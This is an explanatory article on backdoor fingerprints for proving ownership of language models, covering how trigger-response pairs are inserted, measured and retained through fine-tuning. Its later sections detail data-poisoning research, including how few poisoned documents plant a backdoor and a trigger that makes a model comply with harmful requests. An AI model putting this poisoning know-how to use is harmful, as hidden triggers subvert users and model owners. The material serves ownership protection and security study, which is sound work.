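# How few trigger-response pairs a language model can memorise, and what that means for backdoor fingerprints

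## What is a backdoor fingerprint, and what does it mean for one to be memorised?

A backdoor fingerprint is a set of one or more secret prompt-response pairs that the maker of a language model trains into it before release, in order to recognise copies later. Each fingerprint pair has a key, which is a prompt that nobody would type by accident, and a response, which is a fixed answer that an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the keys and counts the correct responses. In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. Attackers also plant backdoors in models that belong to other people.

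### The owner's problem

Many developers publish the weights of their models, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. The weights usually come with a licence, which may forbid commercial use or restrict derivative models. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on other data (fine-tuning), serve the result through a web interface and present it as original work. This puts a large investment at risk. Training Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, occupied 2,048 specialised processors for 23 days (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2024).

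Such copying does happen. In May 2024 a Stanford team announced a model called Llama3-V. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese firm ModelBest. ModelBest then confirmed that both models could read Chinese characters from the Warring States period, a very rare skill, and that they made identical mistakes. The students apologised. ModelBest's model happened to have unusual behaviour that helped reveal the copying. A backdoor fingerprint is unusual behaviour that a developer deliberately adds to a model in advance for this purpose.

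Comparing weights directly is a poor way to detect copied models. Xu and colleagues measured a distance of 189 between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2, but only 145 for Amber, an unrelated model. Heavy fine-tuning can thus move a copy's weights further from the original than those of an unrelated model. The owner also can't compare weights if the copier offers only a web interface.

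Recent work assumes that whoever copies a model is fairly capable. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the adversary has the full weights and may suspect that the model contains a fingerprint, but does not know what it looks like. This adversary can fine-tune the model, compress it, or block prompts that look abnormal. Fine-tuning matters most for how many pairs an owner needs, and it can be extensive. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind the company's coding model came from the base model, Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, described the arrangement as an authorised partnership, so this was not a case of theft, but it gives an idea of how much further training a fingerprint might have to survive.

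A fingerprint identifies a model, whereas a text watermark marks a model's output so that readers can tell where it came from.

### One pair from insertion to verification

Xu and colleagues make each key with a script that draws between eight and fifteen fragments from a list of classical Chinese phrases, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The script joins the fragments, shuffles the characters into nonsense and adds the word "FINGERPRINT". The response is ハリネズミ (*harinezumi*), Japanese for hedgehog. For owners who expect to reach a suspect model only through its interface, the researchers prefer a longer key that puts the same nonsense inside a request to decrypt a message.

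Insertion is a short round of fine-tuning on the pair. Training on nonsense alone can damage a model, so Xu and colleagues add five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers for every pair. This is a form of regularisation, which means anything added during insertion to keep the model close to what it was. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, instead mix in text that the original model generated and pull the weights part of the way back towards their old values at each step. Xu and colleagues inserted ten pairs into a model with 13 billion parameters in under a minute.

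The owner then releases the fingerprinted model and keeps the key secret. The order matters because models derived from an earlier, unmarked release do not inherit the fingerprint, as *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) points out.

The model then goes through downstream fine-tuning, which is further training by a recipient who doesn't know the keys. Xu and colleagues simulated this with public instruction and conversation datasets, running three passes over each, for a total of roughly 45,000 to 219,000 training instances. None of this data was chosen to remove the hedgehog pair, so any loss of the pair is a side effect of learning something else.

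The last step is verification, in which the owner sends the key to the suspect model and checks for the response. If there are several pairs, the owner decides in advance how many keys must produce the right response to prove the claim. Xu and colleagues required all of them, which is stricter than necessary.

This kind of verification is black-box, meaning that the owner sees only the model's answers. White-box verification also uses the suspect model's weights, and one version of Xu and colleagues' method depends on it. To insert the fingerprint, they train the model's embedding table (the part that turns pieces of text into numbers) together with a small extra component, the F-Adapter, which they keep secret. To test a suspect model, they combine its embedding table with the F-Adapter and the rest of the originally published model, then send the key to that hybrid. The test therefore leaves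 out most of the weights that the copier changed. On Llama 2 7B with the short form of key, the white-box version recovered 100% of responses after downstream fine-tuning, compared with 44% when the fingerprint was inserted by ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, which permits a black-box test. The paper's much-cited demonstration that a single pair can survive also comes from the white-box version.

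### What counts as memorised

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Insertion raises the probability of the response when the key precedes it. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th key, $y_i$ for its response, $M$ for the number of pairs and $\theta$ for the weights. Nasery and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, fine-tune the model to minimise

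$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Each term is zero when the model gives the response a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. Nasery and colleagues choose responses to which the unmodified model gives an average probability of about 0.014. A response with exactly that probability contributes a loss of 4.3. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99. For a response of several tokens, $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the key and the tokens before it.

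However, verification usually checks the generated text rather than the loss, and that text depends on how the software picks each token from the probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the response appears only if each of its tokens ranks first at its step, however much training has raised their probabilities. A one-token response with a probability of 0.40 passes if its nearest rival has 0.30 and fails if the rival has 0.41. A total loss below 0.69 guarantees success, because every token in the response then has a probability above one half. Above that level, success depends on the probabilities of the rival tokens.

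"Memorised" is a yes-or-no label based on a continuous quantity, the probability the model gives the response token after the trigger. That probability may be 0.99 for one pair and 0.51 for another, and both count as memorised on the day of release. A small change in the weights can make the model forget the second pair while the first stays well above the threshold. A pair is forgotten once another token becomes more likely than the response token, even if the model retains some trace of the pair.

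Commercial interfaces often sample instead, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Xu and colleagues tested twelve fine-tuned models both ways, using the longer keys. Llama 2 7B, after training on a dataset called Dolly, gave every response under greedy decoding and an average of 91.3% of them at a temperature of 0.7. Amber, after training on a different dataset, rose from 75% to 87.5%, presumably because sampling can still produce a response that is now only the second most likely.

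All ten of Xu and colleagues' keys share one response, ハリネズミ ("hedgehog"). A model could store ten separate associations, or it could learn something closer to a rule, that scrambled characters with a fingerprint request call for ハリネズミ. The researchers checked by sending similar keys that they had never inserted. Most of the twelve models almost never gave the response to these keys, but Llama 2 13B, after training on Dolly, gave it to 35.7% of them. *CTCC* (2025) distinguishes many-to-one fingerprints like these from one-to-one fingerprints, in which every key has its own response. Ten keys that share a response may give a model fewer things to memorise than ten one-to-one pairs do.

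### Measuring success and damage

The standard score is the fingerprint success rate (FSR), the share of keys that get the right response. For $n$ keys and a model $\mathcal{M}$,

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathcal{M}(x_i) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues compute it once before release, to see whether insertion worked, and again after downstream fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) still uses the same formula.

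The retention rate, which many papers call persistence, is the share of inserted pairs that the model still answers correctly after later training. It equals the FSR measured after that training if the owner tests every inserted key. The rate is lowered both by pairs the model never learned and by pairs it learned and then forgot. Suppose an owner inserts ten pairs, the model learns eight, and six survive fine-tuning. The FSR falls from 80% to 60%, so the retention rate is 60%, but the model kept 75% of the pairs it learned. The FSRs from before and after fine-tuning are therefore both needed to tell whether small sets are hard to learn or easy to forget. With a single pair, each model can score only 0% or 100%, so any figure in between must be an average over several models or runs.

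Not every paper defines FSR this way. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) runs the owner's whole verification procedure five times and defines FSR as the share of runs that detect the fingerprint. This measures whether the set of pairs can still prove ownership rather than whether each pair survives, so a model could forget most of its pairs and still score 100% if enough remained to pass the test each time.

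A fingerprint is harmless if inserting it leaves the model's ordinary performance unchanged. Researchers check this by running standard benchmarks before and after insertion. For Llama 2 7B, Xu and colleagues report an average score of 52.7 before and 53.4 after, across a broad set of tasks with no worked examples in the prompt. Without the harmlessness requirement, memorisation would be much less of a problem, because an owner could train on the pairs until every response was nearly certain.

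### Four meanings of "few"

Papers on fingerprinting often describe a method as needing only a few examples, and the phrase can refer to any of four numbers.

The budget is the number of distinct fingerprint pairs in the model. Xu and colleagues used ten pairs in most of their experiments and one in their smallest, while Nasery and colleagues used up to 24,576.

Training instances are all the rows of the dataset used to insert the fingerprint, including ordinary data. Ten pairs with five ordinary examples each make 60 instances, and one such pair makes six. For an ownership trigger, *Backdoor4Good* (2026) trains by default on 200 samples that contain the trigger and 200 that do not, so it uses 400 instances to teach one association between a secret phrase and an ownership statement.

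An exposure is one training update that includes a given pair. *DNF* makes 30 passes over its fingerprint data, so each example gets 30 exposures. The budget therefore doesn't determine how many exposures each pair gets.

The owner also chooses how many keys to send at verification. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses 20 and describes a trade-off in which more queries make the result less noisy but cost more. An owner may have good reason not to use every key at once. Nasery and colleagues argue that a key may become public once the owner has tested it, after which a dishonest host can block it. In that worst case, an owner with 1,000 pairs who uses 20 per test can run only fifty tests.

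### The claim about small budgets

Xu and colleagues state a common intuition in the January 2024 version of *Instructional Fingerprinting*. They deliberately chose a small number of fingerprint pairs as the harder case, because "fewer fingerprint pairs make memorization more difficult, and easier to be erased" when someone fine-tunes the model on a larger dataset. The corresponding paragraph of the version published at the NAACL conference that June no longer has this sentence, but the paper still describes retention from a single pair as challenging.

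The comparison behind the claim conflates two of the four numbers. Xu and colleagues contrast their ten pairs with an earlier method that, they write, would use 14,000 on a collection of film-review sentences. But that method inserts the same few trigger words into many sentences and teaches the model to connect them with one label, so the 14,000 are training instances that repeat very few distinct secrets. If the earlier fingerprint had proved easier to learn, repetition could explain that as well as budget could.

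The claim also has two parts, and one could be true without the other. The first, about insertion, is that a small budget lowers the FSR before release. The second, about forgetting, is that a small budget lowers the retention rate afterwards. Xu and colleagues tried nothing above ten pairs, and they said they used ten instead of one to have a buffer in case fine-tuning erased some. This is sensible because ten pairs give the owner more chances that at least one survives, but that would be true even if each pair were exactly as fragile as a single pair would be. Experiments with budgets from one pair to 24,576 now make it possible to test both parts of the claim and to track what happens to each pair separately from what happens to the set.

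## How few examples does a model need to memorise a pair?

One pair is enough, and a model can learn it from as few as six rows of training data. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a single fingerprint pair and five ordinary instructions. The model still gave the right response after downstream fine-tuning on each of five datasets, which implies that it had learned the pair. The test was white-box, so it doesn't prove that six rows suffice for a black-box test. But it does rule out the strongest version of the claim about small budgets, that a single pair gives a model too little to learn from. A small budget might still need more training per pair, or might work only with some methods.

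### Ten pairs inserted in three ways

Xu and colleagues inserted ten pairs into each of eleven models, training on the same 60 rows in three different ways. Full training updates every weight, embedding-only training updates just the embedding table, and adapter training updates that table and the secret F-Adapter. In their chart of the average FSR before release across the eleven models, full training and adapter training both have a high FSR, and embedding-only training has the lowest. Their table comparing the method with earlier ones lists an FSR of 100% for the method as a whole.

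All three cases used the same number of examples, so that number can't explain why embedding-only training did worse. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of weights that this training can change. The embedding table holds one entry per token, and each token also occurs in many ordinary prompts, so the table is poorly suited to storing a response to one particular sequence. Embedding-only training also lowered benchmark scores the most. Full training lowered them less, but the researchers still described the models as overfitted to nonsense.

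They then found two ways to make insertion by full training gentler. The first was to train the model on the response alone. Their first runs had also trained it to predict the key, which did more harm because the model had to learn to reproduce random characters. The second was to replace the short key with the longer decryption request, which lowered the loss at the start of training from often above 3 to around 1. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for each correct token, and a loss of 1 to about 37%. The model therefore had less to learn with the longer key, although the budget was the same.

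### Repetition in place of variety

A fingerprint pair is a single association, and a model can learn it by meeting it repeatedly. A simplified calculation shows why. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that training could adjust these scores directly. With the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the response, each exposure would change the score $z$ of the response token as follows:

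$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(1-p).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each update. The update is large while $p$ is small and shrinks as $p$ approaches 1.

How far these pushes must raise a response's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, depends on its starting probability. Raising the probability from 0.014, the average for Nasery and colleagues before insertion, to 0.9 takes the log-odds from −4.3 to 2.2, a rise of 6.5. A response that starts at 1 in 128,000 needs a rise of 14 to reach the same probability. In this calculation, repeated exposure to one pair can produce either rise without a second pair. Real training adjusts weights that all prompts share, so pairs can help or hinder one another, but the basic mechanism is the same.

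Earlier studies of ordinary training data attributed the memorisation of whole samples mainly to duplicates of those samples, according to *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a fingerprinting method from Microsoft that deliberately uses repetition. The method starts with ten questions, which are either strings of ten random tokens or sensible but unusual queries. Each response comes from a list of 256 short phrases such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A cryptographic hash of the question, the full set of questions and the list of phrases determines the phrase for each question. This stops a dishonest owner from choosing responses to match what somebody else's model already outputs.

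The training set contains multiple copies of each pair, many with different instructions before the question or a few random tokens around it. Russinovich and colleagues train on this data until the model gives each of the ten responses a probability of at least 90%, rather than for a fixed number of passes. Any probability above 50% guarantees that greedy decoding produces the response.

They tested the method on four models. Before training, the average probability of the right response ranged from about 1 in 80 million to 1 in 2,000. After training, it was at least 99.9% for random questions on every model, and between 93.8% and 99.9% for sensible ones. The models thus memorised ten pairs with near-certain recall, even when the questions were random strings that were almost certainly absent from their earlier training data.

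The number of pairs does little to determine how long training takes. On eight A100 processors, the base version of Llama 3 8B needed about eight minutes to learn ten pairs. The instruction-tuned version, with random questions, took 523, 611 and 71 minutes in three runs. The two versions train on differently prepared data, which could explain some of the gap between them, but the three instruction-tuned runs used the same number of questions and still differed almost ninefold. Training continues until the slowest pair is learned, so a single difficult pair could prolong a whole run.

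Nasery and colleagues give a clearer idea of how many exposures a pair needs. They process all their pairs in every update, so each pass gives each pair one exposure. They allow at most 40 passes but stop earlier if the loss falls below 0.005, usually within a few passes. In a detection test that appears to involve no later training, their models gave the right response to about the same share of triggers with 1,024 pairs (99.2%) as with 4,096 (99.3%).

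However, Nasery and colleagues found that the average probability of the response after insertion falls as they add pairs, because regularisation keeps the weights close to their old values and more pairs must share a limited change in the weights. Xu and colleagues' claim implies the opposite. In these experiments, the models learned each pair more firmly when the set was small, which also matters for how well the pair survives later training.

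### Ten questions or a hundred

The most direct opposing evidence comes from Russinovich and colleagues. When they raised the number of questions from ten to 100 on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, training converged faster and the responses held up better under unfamiliar instructions, though each pass over the data took more computation. These results were the same for random and sensible questions.

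The larger set's faster convergence is weak evidence that small sets are harder to learn. Russinovich and colleagues don't give the number of passes or the training time. If they counted passes, the comparison favours the larger set, because a pass over its 100 questions contains about ten times as many fingerprint examples as a pass over the smaller set and, at the same batch size, about ten times as many updates. The larger set could finish in a fifth of the passes and still need twice the updates. It also gives the model more chances to learn a rule common to all the pairs, which is to ignore other instructions when a fingerprint question appears. Learning that rule could help with each pair without making the individual associations any easier to store.

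Russinovich and colleagues do quantify the effect on ordinary performance. The table gives percentage changes from the original model's scores on four standard benchmarks.

| Fingerprint set (Russinovich and colleagues) | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random questions | 0.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 100 random questions | +0.5 | +0.3 | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| 10 sensible questions | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
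| 100 sensible questions | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 | +0.7 |

They see no significant loss of general ability in these figures. The only consistent drop is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models trained on the larger sets did worse on it than those trained on the smaller ones.

### Storage space is not the constraint

If small sets are learnable, the next worry is that large ones might fill the model up. They come nowhere near it. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a one-token response chosen at random carries $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits of information. For the largest set that Nasery and colleagues inserted, the total is

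$$24{,}576 \times 17 \approx 0.42 \text{ million bits},$$

or about 52 kilobytes. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is roughly 19,000 for every bit.

This counts only the responses, and the model must also recognise the keys. On the pessimistic assumption that it stores every key verbatim, as sixteen tokens of 17 bits each, the keys and responses together would take 7.1 million bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per parameter. The margin is wide enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate of how much a model can hold.

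The true requirement is probably smaller, because Nasery and colleagues choose responses that are sensible but unlikely, rather than random. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, and by this measure their responses average about 7.4 bits each. All 24,576 together add only about 0.18 million bits to what the model could already predict.

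Memorising pairs harms a model's ordinary performance well before the model runs out of capacity. When Nasery and colleagues paired natural English keys with random responses, the model's benchmark scores dropped significantly beyond 256 pairs. The responses in a set that size total about half a kilobyte, far too little to fill a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the model has to change a great deal to give an unrelated answer to a natural prompt. One of their keys begins "The world is full of beautiful things", which resembles many prompts users might type. Training the model to follow it with an arbitrary word is likely to disturb its answers to those prompts too.

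Their other experiments fit this explanation. Keys made of random tokens did little harm even in large numbers, presumably because they are so far from normal text. The choice of response also mattered. With 1,024 English keys and regularisation, the average benchmark score was 55.8 for random responses and 61.1 for the unlikely but sensible ones. Without regularisation, the scores were 43.5 and 58.0.

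Smaller models also have spare capacity. Nasery and colleagues inserted up to 8,192 pairs into Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and saw negligible loss of performance. Even with 8,192 pairs, the 1-billion-parameter model has about 7,000 parameters for every bit of response.

### When the key has to work in other contexts

So far, the owner has sent the model the exact text used in training. But a company that hosts a copied model may add its own instructions before every user's message, and this small change can make even a perfectly memorised pair fail. Nasery and colleagues found that adding such instructions cut the share of correct responses from 99.2% to 55.1% in a model with 1,024 pairs. Training with a set of different instructions brought the share back to 98.5%.

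Russinovich and colleagues saw even sharper failures. When the training data lacked varied instructions, telling a model to answer like a pirate defeated the fingerprint on every model they tested. After training with varied instructions, the probability of the fingerprint response stayed above 99% for random questions and averaged 82.8% for sensible ones. Six different instructions were enough for random questions but not for sensible ones. The researchers attribute this to random tokens standing out so strongly that the model can rely on them and ignore everything else.

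A conventional backdoor is harder to learn, because its trigger has to work in any text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many examples a model needs to learn to produce gibberish whenever a certain string appears. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through each model's training data. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double the usual amount. The researchers ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

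Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 new prompts and measured how much it raised the output's perplexity, or unpredictability. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the absolute number mattered much more than the share. The minimum lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the experiment could not show whether it varies with model size within that range.

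The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. This second experiment used one example per update and each example only once, so the number of poisoned examples is also the number of exposures to the trigger.

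### Why a rule takes more examples than a pair

The 250 documents all teach one association, between one trigger and one kind of behaviour, in different surrounding text, so they are not equivalent to 250 fingerprint pairs. Wang and colleagues distinguish sample-wise memorisation, in which a model remembers a whole training example, from element-wise memorisation, in which it connects one part of an input with an output, whatever the rest of the input contains. They say that a model has memorised a trigger to degree $\beta$ if adding the trigger produces the target output with a probability of at least $\beta$, for any input that lacks the trigger and would otherwise get a different output. A fingerprint with a fixed key, however, only has to work for one input.

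A single poisoned document is compatible with many rules. The model could learn to produce gibberish after that particular opening, after any text on the same subject, or after the trigger. More documents eliminate the wrong rules, because the trigger is the only thing they all share. An owner who always sends the same key doesn't need to eliminate the wrong rules, since any rule that covers the key will pass the test. If anything, the owner wants the narrowest rule, so that similar prompts don't set off the response by accident. This is why Russinovich and colleagues add rephrased questions on the same topics to their training data, paired with the model's ordinary answers.

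Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a trigger's error on new inputs, which falls as the trigger appears in a larger share of the training examples. Souly and colleagues found that the share hardly matters once the number of those examples is fixed. The results are compatible because the actual error can be much lower than the limit, and because the share and the number rise together in a dataset of fixed size. But Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on small text classifiers, so the results from large generative models are the better guide for an owner deciding how many examples to prepare.

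The difference between one pair and 250 documents still does not show how many more examples a model needs to learn a general rule. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents thinly through a model's initial training data, while an owner adds a fingerprint to a finished model through concentrated training. They also counted any sufficiently garbled output as a success, whereas a fingerprint needs a specific response. Most importantly, each new document both added a new context and exposed the model to the trigger again. Souly and colleagues did not train a model on ten documents 25 times each, so their results can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

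### Spreading exposures over updates

How densely the poisoned samples are packed into training also matters. Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, with poisoned samples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how many of the 1,024 samples in a batch were poisoned. When the poisoned samples were packed more densely, the model needed more of them in total to reach the same success rate, but slightly fewer gradient steps. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, as well as enough poisoned samples.

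This is plausible because the model processes every example in a batch with the same weights, then averages the results into one update. A second copy of a pair in the same batch gives that pair more influence on the average but supplies no new information. In a later batch, the same copy would act on the updated weights and correct whatever error remained. Packing many poisoned samples into each batch can therefore be wasteful. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, where every sample in a batch was poisoned, four updates were enough for a high success rate but used 4,096 samples. The researchers leave the hypothesis for others to test, and they saw the effect only in batches with many poisoned samples. The hypothesis suggests that extra copies of a fingerprint pair help most when they fall in different updates.

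The learning rate also changes how many examples a model needs. Using 1,000 examples in total, Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1 to 16, and the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Any count of the exposures needed therefore holds only for a particular learning rate. An owner can't raise the rate indefinitely, because a higher rate also moves the model further from its original behaviour.

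Finally, the number can depend on what the model learned just before. In fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 20 poisoned examples at the start planted a backdoor that the harmless examples after them did not completely remove. When the poisoned examples came after the harmless ones, 20 failed to plant a backdoor, but 100 succeeded. With fewer harmless examples beforehand, fewer poisoned ones were enough. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Owners usually insert a fingerprint as the last step before release, so a recipe that works on a base model may need more exposures on one that has already been heavily fine-tuned.

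## Are a few pairs forgotten more easily than many?

No experiment shows that a model forgets a pair more easily because it holds few others. The evidence for that idea is a handful of outcomes in one early paper. In larger experiments, the share of pairs that survive later training falls as the set grows, which suggests the opposite. A small set is still vulnerable because it has few or no spare pairs.

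### Ten pairs against one

Xu and colleagues compared three kinds of key on Llama 2 7B, first with ten pairs and then with one. The first kind, from an older method called WLM, contains the common words "green idea nose". The second, which they call Direct, is just the word "FINGERPRINT", and the third is their own scrambled string. They inserted all three with the secret F-Adapter, fine-tuned copies of each model on five instruction datasets, and checked the responses.

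| Key (Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B) | Ten pairs: average FSR after fine-tuning | One pair: datasets survived |
|---|---|---|
| WLM | 26% | 0 of 5 |
| Direct | 70% | 2 of 5 |
| Scrambled string | 100% | 5 of 5 |

The first two rows look like support for the claim that fewer pairs are easier to erase. But five outcomes per row are very few. Suppose a lone pair were exactly as durable as one pair among ten, so that its chance of surviving each dataset equalled the ten-pair average. For WLM, the chance of surviving on none of the five would be

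$$(1-0.26)^5 \approx 0.22,$$

and for Direct, the chance of surviving on two or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.16.$$

If the budget made no difference, results this poor would still occur about one time in five for WLM and one time in six for Direct.

The data lean towards the claim but don't establish it. Across the two rows, the lone pairs survived in two of ten cases, where the ten-pair rates predict 4.8 survivals. At those rates, the chance of two or fewer is about 0.05. However, this calculation treats the ten outcomes as independent, although both methods used the same base model and the same five datasets. It also treats the ten-pair averages as exact. If the ten pairs in a copy tend to survive or vanish together, each average effectively rests on five training runs, and comparing five runs with five others can't separate 70% from 40%. On the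 other hand, if survival varied a lot between datasets, which the averages would hide, the true probabilities for the separate rows would be lower than 0.22 and 0.16.

The scrambled strings showed no drop, but that isn't conclusive either. A pair with only a 55% chance of surviving each dataset would still survive all five about one time in twenty.

Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the number of pairs, because the runs also differed in other ways. The ten-pair run used 60 training instances and the one-pair run used six, so with the same batch size and number of passes, the smaller run would have had about a tenth as many updates. The ten scrambled keys also shared one response, so training on any one of them reinforced the response for the other nine, which can't happen with a single pair.

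The Direct row is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues describe its key as always being "FINGERPRINT". If so, the ten Direct pairs are one pair copied ten times, and comparing ten with one tests the effect of more exposures, not more distinct pairs. But a single key tested with greedy decoding scores either 0% or 100% on each copy of the model, so an average over five copies should be a multiple of 20%. The reported average is 70%, which suggests that the ten inputs differed in some way.

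The single-pair test also covered only one model and was white-box, so it provides little evidence about whether a single pair would survive in a model that the owner can only query.

### One pair that survived a black-box test

*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a single pair under those harder conditions. The pair was made from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries the model learned little about because they almost never occurred in its training text. Such entries arise because developers usually fix the vocabulary before training.

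Cai and colleagues looked for these tokens by examining the model's unembedding matrix, the last component, which has one row per token and turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Training pushes down the scores of tokens that never appear, so their rows become similar. They averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, then selected the 2% of the vocabulary whose rows were most similar to that average.

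Their key was a string of 11 to 15 under-trained tokens, and the response was a string of five. They trained four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for 30 passes over a dataset containing only copies of this pair. All four learned it. But when they built the pair from tokens drawn at random from the full vocabulary, Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B failed to learn it under the same training.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the fingerprinted Llama 2 7B Chat on four datasets: GSM8K (mathematics problems), Dolly (15,000 instructions), ShareGPT (100,000 conversations) and Aya (200,000 multilingual examples). They made three passes over the first two and one over the others. The model still gave the right response after fine-tuning on each dataset. They write that the fingerprint also survived in Vicuna and AmberChat, but they give figures only for Llama 2 and report no such test for Gemma.

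Under-trained tokens are well placed to survive because ordinary fine-tuning text seldom contains them. When a token is absent from the text, training has almost no reason to change its row in the embedding table. A similar thing happens at the output. With the usual training loss $L$, the gradient for the score $z_j$ of token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[\,j \text{ is the correct token}\,],$$

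where $p_j$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token. An under-trained token is almost never the correct one, so only $p_j$ remains, and in ordinary text $p_j$ is close to zero. Fine-tuning therefore barely touches these tokens at either end of the model. It still changes the layers in between, which every prompt shares, so the pair isn't completely safe.

A lone pair trained without ordinary data might also survive because the model has learned a broad rule, such as giving the response to any strange text. Cai and colleagues checked for this by sending each model 500 random strings of tokens. Llama 2 gave the fingerprint response to 5.6% of them and Vicuna to 2.8%, while AmberChat and Gemma never gave it, so these models had mostly learned the pair itself. But when the researchers used the same training with a key in the style of Xu and colleagues' scrambled strings, Llama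 2 and Gemma gave the response to every random string. A rule that broad might easily survive fine-tuning, but it would be poor evidence of ownership.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of budget, because Cai and colleagues' pair also had unusual tokens and at least 30 exposures. It probably had many more, since copies of it filled the training set. But the pair survived 200,000 examples of later training in a black-box test, so a single pair isn't always forgotten.

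### The same keys on other models

Later tests of under-trained tokens were much less favourable. *FPEdit* (2025), which introduces a rival method, tested them on four models. It then trained copies of each model for three passes over Alpaca-GPT4, ShareGPT or Dolly, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

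Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) also used LoRA to insert the fingerprint, in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues behind *Instructional Fingerprinting*.) They either inserted the fingerprint directly into WizardMath 7B, a mathematical model descended from Llama 2, or trained the LoRA matrices on the original Llama 2 and transferred them to WizardMath.

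| Fingerprinted model | Later training | FSR afterwards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fine-tuning | 100% on GSM8K, Dolly, ShareGPT and Aya | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | All weights or LoRA | 100% on all three datasets | *FPEdit* |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | All weights | 0% on all three datasets | *FPEdit* |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LoRA | Alpaca-GPT4 24%, ShareGPT 3%, Dolly 74% | *FPEdit* |
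| Mistral 7B | All weights or LoRA | 0% on all three datasets | *FPEdit* |
| GPT-J 6B | All weights or LoRA | 0% on all three datasets | *FPEdit* |
| WizardMath 7B, direct insertion | LoRA | Alpaca 5% and 55%, ShareGPT 0% and 5%, Dolly 50% and 25% | Xu, Yan and colleagues |
| WizardMath 7B, transferred | LoRA | Alpaca 20% and 25%, ShareGPT 5% and 5%, Dolly 70% and 35% | Xu, Yan and colleagues |

In the WizardMath rows, the first figure for each dataset comes from a sample of 10,000 examples (6,000 for ShareGPT) and the second from a sample of 3,000.

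The zeros are mostly due to forgetting rather than failed insertion. Before later training, the four models in *FPEdit* had an average FSR of 89.5%, so even if three scored 100%, the fourth scored at least 58%. The perfect record on Llama 2 therefore seems to depend partly on that model, and an owner shouldn't expect the same result on other models.

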